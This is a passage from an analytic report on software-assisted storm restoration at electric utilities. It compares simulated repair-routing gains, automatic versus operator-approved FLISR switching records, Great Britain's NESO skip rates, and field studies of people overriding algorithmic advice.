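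In *The Information-Collecting Vehicle Routing Problem*, Al-Kanj, Powell and Bouzaiene-Ayari (2023) built a simulator from circuit data supplied by PSE&G, the largest utility in New Jersey, and talked to the company about how it looks for faults. Their work is therefore closer to real control-room practice than most. In the customary method, called escalation, staff plot the calls from customers without power, trace the lines back to the first point common to all the calls, and send a truck there. If the truck finds no fault that explains all the calls, it works its way down the lines towards the callers. This works well for a single fault, but a storm usually causes several.

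Their alternative keeps an estimate of the probability that each section of line has a fault, and updates it with every call and everything the crew sees. To choose the next stop, the program simulates many ways the storm could continue and picks the stop that does best on average. A stop can be worth making for the information it provides as well as for the repair.

The researchers simulated 200 storms, each with about six faults and a single truck. When 1% of affected customers called, the truck took about 22 hours under escalation to repair the faults that could be found, and missed one on average. Under the new method, it repaired every fault in about nine hours, and customer-hours lost fell by a third, from 23,400 to 15,800. When every affected customer called, which is roughly the information that smart meters provide, the truck still took 20 hours under escalation. It took seven under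 the new method, with 46% fewer customer-hours lost.

The truck in the simulation always goes where the program sends it. This matters because part of the gain comes from visiting streets that nobody has called from. An operator with a queue of angry callers could easily mistake such a suggestion for an error and send the truck to the callers instead. If so, operators would tend to reject the suggestions that make the method better than escalation. Choosing a stop also took about two and a half minutes of computing, longer than the wait that Eversource's operators called unacceptable, though Al-Kanj and colleagues expect that faster implementations could reduce it.

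The escalation rule also simplifies what the utility does. PSE&G's control centre combines escalation with other methods, and utilities rely on their staff's experience to guess where faults are. The simulation left out that experience, so it probably understates what a good dispatcher would achieve, particularly late in the search, when the rule follows up calls one by one and a person might remember which line runs through old trees.

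The largest claimed gains come from coordinating two networks. Gas pipelines need electricity for their compressors, and some power stations need gas, so the best repair order in one network depends on the state of the other. In *Last-Mile Restoration for Multiple Interdependent Infrastructures*, Coffrin, Van Hentenryck and Bent (2012) simulated 33 cases of hurricane damage to a power network and a gas network, with between 10 and 120 broken components. To represent current practice, they assumed each company ranks its components by their share of the network's normal flow. The optimised order served about two and a half times as much demand during the restoration as this ranking did. In individual cases the gain ranged from 6% to more than sevenfold.

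A rule based on normal flow is a weak baseline after a hurricane because it ignores which damaged lines depend on which, something any experienced engineer would take into account. The simulation also left out travel and treated repairs as equal steps, so a quick repair counted the same as a long one. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a comparison with competent people at two companies who telephone each other.

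Coffrin and colleagues' method produces one repair list for the power and gas networks, so operators at both companies would have to accept the joint ranking. The list may rank a power line to a gas compressor ahead of a line that would reconnect more of the power company's own customers. The power company's managers would then have to explain the ranking to the customers who waited longer.

A utility can start repairs sooner instead of changing their order. *Enhancing Infrastructure Resilience by Using Dynamically Updated Damage Estimates* (2021) compares two ways of using an aerial survey, which gives rough repair times, and a slower ground survey, which corrects them. In the baseline, one crew waits until inspectors have surveyed every damaged line on the ground, then follows the best plan. In the alternative, the crew starts once inspectors have surveyed the first line, and the software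 makes a new plan after each repair. Starting early cut the largest loss of service by up to 57%.

In one set of 100 cases with the same seven damaged lines, starting early was better in 99. In the exception, the aerial survey underestimated the repair time of an important line and overestimated the repair times of the others, so the crew began with the wrong job. An operator who knew that line might have caught the error when reviewing the plan, but the simulation has no such operator, and the crew carries out every plan and revision.

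The baseline may be too pessimistic here as well. The researchers say that utilities in practice do not begin repairs until the assessment is complete, but Shah and colleagues write that both begin as soon as conditions allow, and PG&E's troubleshooters make small repairs on their first visit. The accounts may differ partly because the simulation concerns high-voltage transmission lines and the other two concern local distribution. A utility that already starts some repairs early has less than 57% to gain.

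### How the baseline and the approval step change the result

The size of a simulated gain depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. In *Decision Automation for Electric Power Network Recovery*, Sarkale, Nozhati and colleagues (2019) simulated earthquake damage in Gilroy, California, and found that their method restored power to 80% of residents half a day to a day sooner than assigning crews at random. The result shows that the method works, but no utility assigns crews at random, so it doesn't show how much an operator would gain by accepting the suggestions. The simulated crews carried out the program's assignments without any review.

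Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2026), in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, compared their method with stronger alternatives. They used trial and error in simulated hurricanes and floods to train a neural network to assign crews, then tested it on 300 new simulated storms. In the median storm, 28 megawatt-hours of demand went unserved under the network, compared with 44 under a simple rule that favours the most valuable repair per hour, 39 under a version of that rule that allows for travel, and 30 under a conventional optimisation program that looked two hours ahead.

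The neural network's main advantage over the optimiser was speed. It made a new plan in 0.008 seconds, against the optimiser's 30, so it could respond to each report as it came in. But the full advantage depends on the software acting without human approval, as it does in the simulation, where assignments take effect at once. If an operator needs a minute to approve each plan, the whole process takes about 60 seconds with the neural network and 90 with the optimiser, a much smaller relative difference than in computing time alone. Amani and colleagues did not simulate an approval delay, though it would have been simple to add.

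One comparison with people's actual decisions gave a more modest result. In the 2016 MIT thesis *Electric utility storm restoration*, Ingram tested a model that suggests where a utility should station its contractor crews during a restoration. The model's suggestions compared well with what the utility had done in earlier storms, and usually came one day sooner. Ingram concluded that the utility's experts were already working efficiently and that the software could help them decide faster. Stationing crews is a coarser decision than ordering repairs, so the test does not show that the experts would order repairs equally well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a written rule represents what an experienced storm manager would do.

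Ingram built a second model that assigns individual jobs to crews, using a method taken from the same experts. Major storms are rare, and some of the people who assign work during them have little experience doing it. A newcomer who follows such a model might make much the same assignments as the company's best dispatcher. An expert would gain less from it and might be right to override it more often.

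For roads and water, most comparisons are between algorithms. *Post-Disaster Repair Crew Assignment Optimization Using Minimum Latency* (2022) covers road, power and water repairs together. Its method divides the damaged sites among the crews, then moves and swaps sites between crews until the plan stops improving. On invented examples and a model of Champaign, Illinois, it gave shorter average waits for service than earlier algorithms. The study did not compare the method with a city's dispatchers, and the calculated gain assumes that each crew keeps to its assigned sites.

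Road clearance would be a particularly good place to test human review because the models that Biswas and colleagues review have different aims. Some minimise the time to remove debris, and others minimise the travel time to critical sites or the total wait at those sites. A road supervisor might reject a correctly calculated suggestion because they disagree with the model's aim. A simulation that assumes full compliance leaves out this kind of disagreement.

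### When operators follow only some of the suggestions

An operator who accepts 80% of the suggestions does not necessarily get 80% of the simulated gain, as the example of the two crews shows. The tool's plan sends crew 1 to ticket B and crew 2 to ticket A, which takes 27 minutes of driving. If the operator locks crew 1 to ticket A because A is closer, crew 2 has to drive to B and the total goes back to 50 minutes, so a single edit removes the entire saving. Elsewhere in the same plan, the operator might swap two crews parked side by side without adding any driving time.

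Partial compliance could turn out better or worse than full compliance, depending on which suggestions the operator changes and why. In the simulations, the software has all the relevant information about the storm, apart from the uncertainties that the researchers chose to include. But in a real storm, an operator who hears that a bridge is closed can improve on the software's plan by rejecting part of it.

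Researchers could learn more from existing simulations by adding a simple simulated operator. One version might reject suggestions at random, another might reject those that look odd, such as a visit to a street with no calls, and a third might correct some of the software's errors after a delay. None would behave like a real person, but they would show which methods keep most of their advantage when people interfere and which lose it after a few edits.

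Eversource could do better than that with its own logs. For each cycle in which an operator changed the plan, the engineers could compare the driving time and priorities of the published plan with those of the original suggestion to calculate the effect of the edits. To find out whether the edits were justified, they would also need the operator's reason and a later field report, for example one confirming that the road was closed.

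## Operating records of power restoration with and without operator approval

Utilities have published results with and without operator approval for one part of storm restoration: FLISR, the software that reroutes power around a fault before a crew repairs it. The main comparison is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), which covers real faults and customers rather than simulated ones. Rerouting power is a different decision from ordering repairs, though, and the records contain much more evidence about how long approval takes than about how many errors it prevents.

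### How FLISR reroutes power

Suppose a feeder serves 1,000 customers in three sections. The 300 nearest the substation are in section A, the next 400 in B and the last 300 in C. Remote-controlled switches separate the sections. At the far end of C is a tie switch, which normally stays open and can connect the feeder to its neighbour. When a tree brings down a wire in B, the breaker at the substation trips and all 1,000 customers lose power. FLISR then takes four steps:

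1. It locates the fault. The sensor between A and B registered the surge of current that a fault draws, and the sensor between B and C did not, so the fault is in B.
2. It opens the switches on both sides of B to isolate the damage.
3. It closes the substation breaker, and the 300 customers in A get their power back.
4. It closes the tie switch, and the neighbouring feeder supplies the 300 customers in C.

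The 400 customers in B have to wait for a crew, but the crew now knows which section to search.

Because a wrong switching action can injure people or damage equipment, the software runs several checks before switching. The software described in Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2021) confirms that the field devices are communicating and that the line beyond the tripped breaker carries no load. It checks for anything that should block switching, such as a truck on the line or a tag (a marker that restricts the use of a switch). It also uses the loads from just before the fault to calculate whether the neighbouring feeder can carry the extra customers.

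Rerouting power takes seconds or minutes and a repair often takes hours, so a five-minute review can be most of the wait for rerouting but only a small part of the wait for a repair. Rerouting is also easier to reverse than sending out a crew, because an operator can reopen a tie switch at once, while a crew at the wrong end of the county has to drive back. The exception is energising a line that someone is touching, because the injury can't be undone.

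FLISR also changes the repair list, because fewer customers are waiting for each repair even though the number of faults is the same. Job A in the earlier worked example had 1,200 customers and needed six hours' work, or 200 customers per hour of work. If switching restores 900 of those customers, the rate falls to 50 and A drops from second place to last. A crew following a ranking calculated before the switching would go to A too early.

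### The results from 2013 and 2014

The Department of Energy's analysis covers 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014, at five companies with federal grants for the equipment. When the software switched automatically, the process typically took less than a minute. It could take five minutes or more if a control-room operator had to validate the plan first.

| Measure and mode | Estimate without the new technology | Actual result | Reduction |
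|---|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, automatic | 231,799 | 104,781 | 55% |
| Customers interrupted, operator approval | 230,388 | 148,917 | 35% |
| Customer-minutes, automatic | 20.7 million | 9.8 million | 53% |
| Customer-minutes, operator approval | 15.0 million | 7.9 million | 47% |

The new technology included switches and sensors as well as software, so the reductions are the effect of the whole package.

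The Department's headline figures are about 270,000 fewer customers interrupted and 38 million fewer customer-minutes of interruption, but the rows in the table above add up to reductions of 208,000 and 18 million. The 38 million cannot be right for these outages, because they would have caused only 35.8 million customer-minutes without any of the new technology. The percentages agree with the detailed figures, so they are safer to use.

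### How much of the difference comes from approval

Approval appears to worsen results by 20 percentage points on the first measure but only six on the second. The way utilities count interruptions could explain much of this difference. The first measure leaves out outages shorter than five minutes, which the industry does not count as sustained.

In the example feeder, suppose the repair in section B takes 90 minutes and that without FLISR everyone would wait for it.

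| Switching | Customers counted as interrupted | Customer-minutes without power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Automatic, after 1 minute | 400 | 36,600 |
| With approval, after 4 minutes | 400 | 38,400 |
| With approval, after 6 minutes | 1,000 | 39,600 |

If an operator takes six minutes instead of four, the entire benefit on the first measure, the number of customers interrupted, disappears, although the 600 customers outside section B wait only two minutes longer. On the second measure, the reduction falls from 57% to 56%. A utility that judged approval by the first measure would greatly overstate the harm from a slightly slow review.

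The actual reduction with operator approval was 35%, so operators probably restored power within five minutes in many cases. NSTAR, a Massachusetts utility in the study, reported that its dispatchers could usually restore service within that time by remote switching, and Duquesne Light makes a similar claim about its operators today.

Customer-minutes are a better measure of how much approval lengthened outages for customers. If the approved operations had achieved the same 53% reduction as the automatic ones, they would have saved about 840,000 more customer-minutes. That is 3.7 minutes for each of the 230,388 customers in the group, or a little over seven minutes each if power could be rerouted to only about half of them. Either an approval delay of several minutes or differences between the utilities would produce a gap of this size.

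Each company chose whether to require operator approval. Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company used automatic switching, CenterPoint Energy in Houston required approval, and NSTAR changed from approval to automatic switching during the project. The comparison is therefore largely between Houston and places with different circuits, weather and staff. Pepco Holdings, for example, had put the technology on its worst-performing feeders.

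The outages also differed in length. The utilities estimated that, without the new technology, customers would have waited an average of 65 minutes in the approval group and 89 minutes in the automatic group. A five-minute delay is a larger share of a 65-minute outage than of an 89-minute one, so approval would look somewhat worse in percentage terms even if the operators were equally quick everywhere.

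The gap in interrupted customers may instead reflect the type of outage. In the same data, the number of interrupted customers fell by 37% when a whole feeder had lost power and by 55% when only part of one had, almost the same percentages as for approved and automatic switching. If most of the faults in the approval group took out whole feeders, outage type could account for nearly all of the 20-point gap. The Department did not publish the results by mode and outage type together, so nobody can check this from the published figures. Outage type is less likely to explain the gap in customer-minutes, because customer-minutes fell by 51% for whole feeders and 50% for partial ones.

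The U.S. Department of Energy also gives no count of wrong or unsafe operations in either mode, or of plans that an operator corrected, so the data do not show how often approval serves its purpose of catching mistakes. As a rough estimate, approval would save as many customer-hours of outage as it adds if it prevented one bad plan in about every 16 operations. This assumes that approved and automatic operations affected similar numbers of customers, so that about 130 of the 266 had approval and the 840,000 customer-minutes come to a little over 100 customer-hours per approved operation. It also assumes that a bad plan would black out a neighbouring feeder with 1,700 customers for an hour.

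No utility would want to automate software that failed that often, so once the software works reliably, the case for approving every operation looks weak on customer-hours alone. The calculation assumes that approval caused the whole difference in customer-minutes, which is the largest effect the data allow. It also leaves out injuries, which could justify a review even if dangerous plans were very rare.

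### Approval as a trial period

NSTAR, now part of Eversource, had 166 schemes for restoring power around loops of connected circuits. Its operators originally worked out and controlled the switching themselves. The company then tested every scheme by having a computer simulation propose the switching sequence and an operator validate it, before making all 166 automatic in 2013.

The trial let NSTAR compare the software's plans with its operators' judgment before relying on the software. The confidence it could gain depended on how many faults occurred and how carefully the operators checked each plan. The Department of Energy doesn't report how many test operations there were or how many plans the operators rejected, so the transition shows that NSTAR was satisfied with the software but not how reliable it was.

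Even if each of the 166 schemes had operated once without a wrong plan, the trial could not have confidently ruled out an error rate just below 1.8%. Software with a 1.8% error rate would still complete 166 operations without a mistake about one time in 20. The calculation also treats the schemes as interchangeable. A mistake in the map of one circuit may stay hidden until that circuit has a fault in a particular place, and 165 successes elsewhere would not reveal it.

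NSTAR found several cases where its radio network lacked the coverage its switching equipment needed. An operator could approve a good sequence and the command might still never reach the switch. Utilities need to test communications and field devices whether or not an operator approves the switching.

Georgia Power, part of Southern Company, built a simulator separate from both its control system and its FLISR software. Engineers used it to test the software on invented faults, and operators trained on it. The simulator removed the need for field trials and let the company test rare combinations of faults without waiting for them to happen. However, engineers can only simulate situations they think of. Southern also needed 20 templates to describe its feeders, instead of the two or three that vendors first offered, which suggests how easily a standard model can misrepresent a local circuit.

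CenterPoint said it kept operator approval in 2014 because it needed more experience. It wanted to be sure that the field devices and central software met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and it planned to try full automation at a limited number of substations first. Both CenterPoint and NSTAR regarded approval as a stage on the way to automatic switching, at least for this task, so the difference between them in 2014 was partly one of timing.

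### Automatic switching that falls back to the operator

A utility can also require approval only in some situations. In automatic mode, Oracle's software executes a switching plan by itself if it predicts no overload. If it predicts an overload, the operator has to review the plan before switching begins. In the example feeder, the software would restore section C automatically on a mild evening but might wait for approval on a hot afternoon, when air conditioning has already loaded the neighbouring feeder heavily.

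The operator in that situation may accept a small, brief overload if the repair will be quick, or may move some of the customers to another feeder if it has room. The operator can also tell the software to stop processing an event, and it stops as early as its current stage allows.

This arrangement focuses the operator's time on plans in which the software has found a problem and avoids approval delays for the rest. But the software can refer only the problems it detects. If the map wrongly shows that a switch connects two lines, the predicted load may look fine and the plan will go ahead, with the operator having no reason to check it until something goes wrong.

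Referrals are also likely to rise in a storm, when the operator is busiest, because neighbouring feeders may have faults of their own or already be carrying rerouted customers, which leaves less spare capacity. Suppose an operator on a normal day handles two faults an hour, the software refers one in ten, and each review takes five minutes. Reviews then take an average of one minute an hour. If a storm brings 40 faults an hour and the software refers four in ten, reviews take 80 minutes of work an hour, and a queue builds up. These rates are invented, but a utility could calculate its own by running the overload check on records of past storms. It could then decide in advance how many people it needs for reviews, or which small overloads the software may accept.

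According to an undated article in PAC World, Southern California Edison's switches could automatically isolate half of the load on an affected feeder. Operators then analysed the fault and did the remaining switching, which could take several minutes, or longer in a storm. Only part of the feeder therefore had to wait for an operator. The company commissioned a project to automate more of the process, with a planned response time of less than a second.

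Conditional automation would also make it easier to learn from disagreements, because operators would decide only the difficult cases. Oracle's software can save an event so that an engineer can later load the network as it was before the fault and work through the switching again. A utility could use these saved cases to compare the plan an operator approved with the alternatives. This comparison would be more reliable than a similar one for repair crews, because an engineer can calculate power flows much more accurately than estimate how long a crew would have taken to clear a road and replace a pole.

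### Practice in 2025 and 2026

CenterPoint's move to automatic switching seems to have taken much longer than its 2014 plans suggested. The consultancy Guidehouse's April 2024 review of the company's investment plans, *Independent Analysis and Review of CenterPoint Energy Houston Electric, LLC's Resiliency Plan*, recommended that CenterPoint analyse the benefits of fully automated schemes for new switches, and possibly for existing ones. This implies that operators were still involved in at least some switching in 2024.

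The company's more recent descriptions are ambiguous about operator approval. Deryl Tumlinson, its vice president of distribution operations, told Texas regulators in January 2025 that the switches may operate automatically or remotely (*Direct Testimony of Deryl Tumlinson*). That August, the regulators approved a $2.7 billion investment plan that, according to Guidehouse, includes automated self-healing technology across the network. CenterPoint Energy's *Greater Houston Resiliency Initiative 2026 Plan* (2026) lists more than 500 new devices "capable of self-healing", and the company promises another 300 during the year. A device that can act by itself may still be set to wait for an operator, so the number of devices does not show how many operations need approval.

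The reported savings are large, but they combine the effects of several measures. Tumlinson estimates that automation saved about 665 million outage minutes, or nearly four hours per customer, in the storms of 2024, including Hurricane Beryl. That total includes savings from TripSavers, devices that can restore a line by themselves after a temporary fault. The estimate comes from testimony supporting a request for further investment. CenterPoint's reduction of 100 million outage minutes in 2025 also includes the effects of stronger poles, tree trimming and underground lines.

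Other utilities have also expanded FLISR. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) reports that PG&E installed it on about 30% of its circuits for $194 million and avoided an estimated 391 million customer-minutes of outage. National Grid's New York coverage grew from 6.4% of customers in March 2024 to about 9% a year later, when 350 schemes served 152,000 customers. The company aims to reach 60%. Alabama Power, another Southern subsidiary, estimates that the technology has spared more than a million customers a sustained outage. This estimate again depends on the five-minute limit.

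None of these newer figures separates automatic operations from approved ones, so they can't be used to update the 2014 comparison. The network has also changed since then. Brian Deaver of EPRI, a non-profit research organisation for the electricity industry, told T&D World that early FLISR systems dealt with feeders whose only source of power was at the substation. Solar panels and other local generators can now supply power from within the feeder, which makes it harder to isolate a fault and restore service. A system that worked well on single-source feeders may need another trial on feeders with local generation.

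Deaver also said that the industry has no standard performance test for FLISR, and that EPRI is developing one. With a common set of test faults, a utility could measure how often the software produces a wrong plan before choosing an approval mode. If operators reviewed the same plans, the tests could also measure how many errors they caught, how many good plans they rejected and how long they took, figures that are missing from the 2014 analysis.

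Faster switching may give operators more work coordinating repairs. DISTRIBUTECH's *Dispatch 2.0* (2026), a conference session summary, describes crew coordination as still highly manual and warns that FLISR can greatly increase operators' workload. It gives no measurements, and the sponsor, WSP, is a consultancy whose speaker proposed AI as the solution. The concern is still plausible because each automatic operation changes which customers have no power and how the circuits connect, and the person assigning crews must track both.

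## Field records of people departing from software advice

The FLISR records count customers and minutes, but not the decisions of the people who approved the switching. Great Britain has a published figure that looks much more like an override rate. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the country's electricity supply and demand, reports every month how often its control room passes over a cheap source of power and uses a more expensive one. The figure is easy to misread, and NESO's own attempt to explain it is a warning to anyone who plans to count overrides. Studies of courts and warehouses have better evidence on whether departing from software advice improves the result. None of these records concerns repair crews, though NESO's come closest in one respect, because grid operators make the decisions under time pressure.

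### What counts as a skip

NESO's engineers balance the grid partly through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which power stations and batteries set prices for changing their output at short notice. An offer is a price for supplying more power, and a bid is a price for supplying less or, for a battery, charging. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction sent at a higher price than an available alternative. Suppose the grid needs 50 megawatt-hours, and a battery offers to supply them at £90 per megawatt-hour while a gas plant offers £120. If the engineer instructs the gas plant, the battery's 50 megawatt-hours count as skipped.

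The skip rate is the skipped volume divided by the volume that was "in merit", meaning the volume the control room would have used if it had chosen strictly by price. NESO first excludes volumes that the engineers could not or should not have used, including power that would make an overloaded line worse, actions taken to keep the network secure, and units that need more than half an hour's notice.

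A skip does not necessarily mean that an engineer rejected a suggestion, because NESO works out the cheapest choice afterwards and the engineer may never have seen it as a recommendation. Software can also cause skips, so an engineer who accepts everything it proposes can still have a high skip rate. The control room's SORT program advises engineers on which units to use, and since December 2023 the newer Open Balancing Platform has let them send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small units with one command.

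The method also assesses each five-minute period separately. An engineer who holds a battery back at four o'clock to save it for the evening peak is counted as skipping it, even if doing so lowers the cost of the whole day. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* confirms that batteries held back in this way still count as skipped.

Batteries behind an overloaded line are a more expensive example. NESO pays the owner of such a battery not to discharge it, so the battery keeps its energy and the owner schedules it to discharge again later. If the line is still overloaded then, NESO pays again. Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* that this cycle added between £58 million and £98 million to costs in 2025. Engineers who expect this may turn down a generator instead of the battery, and NESO records that decision as a skip.

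### The trend through 2025 and 2026

The rate fell a good deal between early 2025 and early 2026, then rose again in the summer.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Fall in percentage points | Fall in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 43% | 31% | 12 | 28% |
| February | 41% | 29% | 12 | 29% |
| March | 38% | 30% | 8 | 21% |
| April | 42% | 31% | 11 | 26% |
| May | 39% | 30% | 9 | 23% |
| July | 42% | 39% | 2.4 | 6% |

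Skip rates averaged 31% in the first half of 2026, down from about 40% a year earlier. That is a fall of about nine percentage points, or more than a fifth. Reports have confused percentage points with percent. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*, for example, gives the fall as 9%. Kirk Wilson and colleagues use the correct unit, describing the fall as about 10 percentage points.

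In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, credits the progress to better data, systems and working methods, and says NESO has already made most of the easy improvements. The summer figures are consistent with this. According to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), the skip rate was 35% in June and 39% in July. The skipped volume in July was 18% higher than a year earlier, up from 205 to 241 gigawatt-hours, but the rate was slightly lower because the in-merit volume grew faster, from 493 to 615 gigawatt-hours.

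Battery owners have complained for years that the control room prefers gas plants. ESS News reports that the skip rate for batteries fell from 49% to 38% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. But in September 2026 Modo Energy, a market-data firm whose customers include energy investors, published *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026). Modo found that batteries offered more than twice as much power between June and August as in the previous summer, while NESO took almost exactly the same amount as it had that summer.

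Both accounts could be right, because the improvement came in the first half of the year and Modo's complaint is about the summer. They also measure different things. An offer affects the skip rate only if its price was low enough to be in merit, so some of the extra offers NESO declined may have been too expensive to count. Modo's comparison covers only offers to discharge, while NESO reported a 48% rise between June and July in the battery bids it accepted in merit order.

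NESO reissued all its figures in May 2025 and again in November 2025 to correct errors in the calculation, according to the notes to its *Skip Rate* (2026) dataset.

Skips can be frequent without costing much. The forum document puts their cost at £2.9 million a month, about 1% of the £302 million that NESO spent on balancing in July 2026. In many cases the unit used must have cost only slightly more than the one skipped. A count of edits to a repair list would be just as hard to interpret, because some edits do far more harm than others, as the example of the two crews showed.

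### Why the control room skipped cheaper power

NESO also commissioned a statistical study of the causes, which concluded in April 2026. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports the results. The study tested 25 hypotheses against more than 25 datasets, looking first for factors that correlated with the skip rate and then for signs that they caused it. It classed effects as strong if they changed the skip rate by more than two percentage points or accounted for more than 5% of the volume concerned, and as weak if they changed the rate by less than half a percentage point or accounted for less than 1% of the volume. Where the tests disagreed, the analysts used their judgment.

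The first of three strong effects came from the measurement method. The control room has to keep some power stations below full output so that they can respond within seconds if the grid's frequency drifts. The method counted this spare capacity as ordinary power that an engineer had either passed over or bought at too high a price.

Reserve services had a similar effect. NESO pays some units in advance to stay available for emergencies. If an engineer uses up that reserve to save a few pounds, it is no longer available for an emergency.

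The remaining strong effect was zonal allocation. The control room divides units into groups such as North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage to share out the work and suit its software. An engineer can choose the cheapest unit in one group while a cheaper one sits unused in another. NESO classifies this as operational discretion, although it can happen without anyone rejecting a software recommendation.

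Individual engineers' decisions had only a weak effect on skipping. The effect was moderate for engineers with few shifts in the data, which might reflect inexperience or noise in a small sample. SORT's advice and the Open Balancing Platform each had a moderate effect, so on NESO's scale the software accounted for more of the skipping than differences between engineers did.

In this study, NESO was explaining its own performance, and it describes its analysis of individuals as having clear limitations. Comparing engineers with one another would also not reveal any habit they all shared, such as a slight distrust of batteries. When the analysts combined the variables in a single model, the results were inconclusive.

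Even so, the study gives strong reason not to treat departures from a ranking as disobedience. Suppose a utility finds that its crews did 30% of jobs out of the order the software proposed. Some crews may have lacked the training for the top job, and a manager may have held a crew back for emergencies. If the utility had split the storm repairs between two districts, a crew in the north might have repaired a line for 40 customers while 400 waited just across the boundary, and both dispatchers could still have been following their own lists.

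NESO has now built the missing constraints for frequency response into the measure and plans to do the same for reserve contracts. But each exclusion lowers the skip rate without changing any instructions, and it can also shield a questionable policy from criticism. At the forum, one participant argued that NESO should buy more reserve in advance instead of skipping batteries to keep them available. NESO's dashboard shows the rate with and without the frequency response exclusion, so readers can see how much of an improvement comes from the change in calculation.

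### Judges who override a risk score

NESO's figures do not show whether the engineers chose well. The most careful field study of that question is about bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judge then decided, and by law the only question was whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, which the study calls misconduct.

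The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. A simple comparison would also favor strict judges, who see little misconduct because they release few people.

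The researchers' solution relied on the rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 80% and 14% of those released commit misconduct, while a more lenient judge releases 90% and the figure is 15%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, an estimate for the whole group, including the people who were detained. Angelova and colleagues repeated this at different score cut-offs to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did.

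On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Algorithm aversion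 after one bad suggestion could be a similar overreaction.

One objection is that the judges may have had aims that the study did not measure. The researchers tried several narrower definitions of misconduct, such as counting only violent crime, and got similar results. The objection would be stronger for repair priorities, because utilities have several legitimate aims and often haven't settled how to weigh them.

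The difference between bail decisions and storm repair decisions probably matters more. These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little new information to add. A storm operator may have just heard from a troubleshooter that the top job on the list is a telephone cable rather than a power line. Unlike an impression of a defendant's character, that fact settles the question. The bail result is a good reason to doubt overrides based on a general feeling about a job, but a weak reason to doubt those based on a field report.

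Bail decisions are also largely separate from one another, whereas sending a crew to one job delays all the others. The result comes from only one city. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice and found frequent overrides but limited evidence on when they help or harm.

Outside pressure can change how often people follow advice without making them better at judging it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. Defendant misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. Regulators and the press also scrutinize storm managers, so if operators start accepting more suggestions after a public inquiry, their utility should not assume that their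 judgment has improved.

### Packers and shopkeepers

In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where packers receive software instructions on which box to use and how to fill it. The packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers departed from the software's recommended box. Sometimes the packer had information that the software lacked. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) explains that the software did not account for some goods folding or squashing, so a packer could fit them into a smaller box than it had recommended. Other times, the packer took a bigger box to avoid a fiddly arrangement.

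Sun and colleagues then changed the software to anticipate these departures, while still allowing packers to override it, and randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. For the packages they had targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new version, compared with 29.5% with the old one, and packing took 4.5% less time.

An operator in a storm room might depart from the software's plan by keeping a crew in its home district, either because the crew knows about a locked gate there or because two crews crossing a boundary are harder to track. If the second reason is common, the software could propose plans with fewer crossings when doing so adds few customer-hours of outage. Operators might then accept a slightly worse plan without changes, when they would have changed the best one.

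The comparison with packing is limited. A packer makes the same kind of choice all day, finds out within seconds whether the goods fit, and does little harm by choosing the wrong box. A storm operator may handle only a few major events a year and learn the result hours later.

Managing spare parts is a little closer to utility work. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* summarises a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the software's demand forecasts. Allowing overrides made results worse on average. The comparison with utility work is limited, though, because the forecasts concerned next month's stock and the merchants had time to think.

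### What a utility would have to log

Housing for homeless people resembles repair scheduling more closely in one way, because places are limited and giving one to a household means another can't have it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied records from St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. Overrides in favour of a type of housing rose when places of that type had recently opened up. They were also more common on Mondays and early in the financial year, possibly because of staffing and intake schedules.

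The study does not measure whether the overrides helped. The records did not contain a suggestion for each household, so the researchers inferred the standard rule from past decisions and treated departures from it as overrides. Some apparent overrides may therefore result from errors in the inferred rule.

A utility can avoid this problem by saving each suggestion when the software makes it, as the Eversource tool does. Besides the suggestion and the edit, the log should hold the operator's reason, the time the review took and the outcome. The table shows a possible entry for the earlier three-job example, in which job A serves 1,200 customers, B serves 500 and C serves 90.

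| Record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
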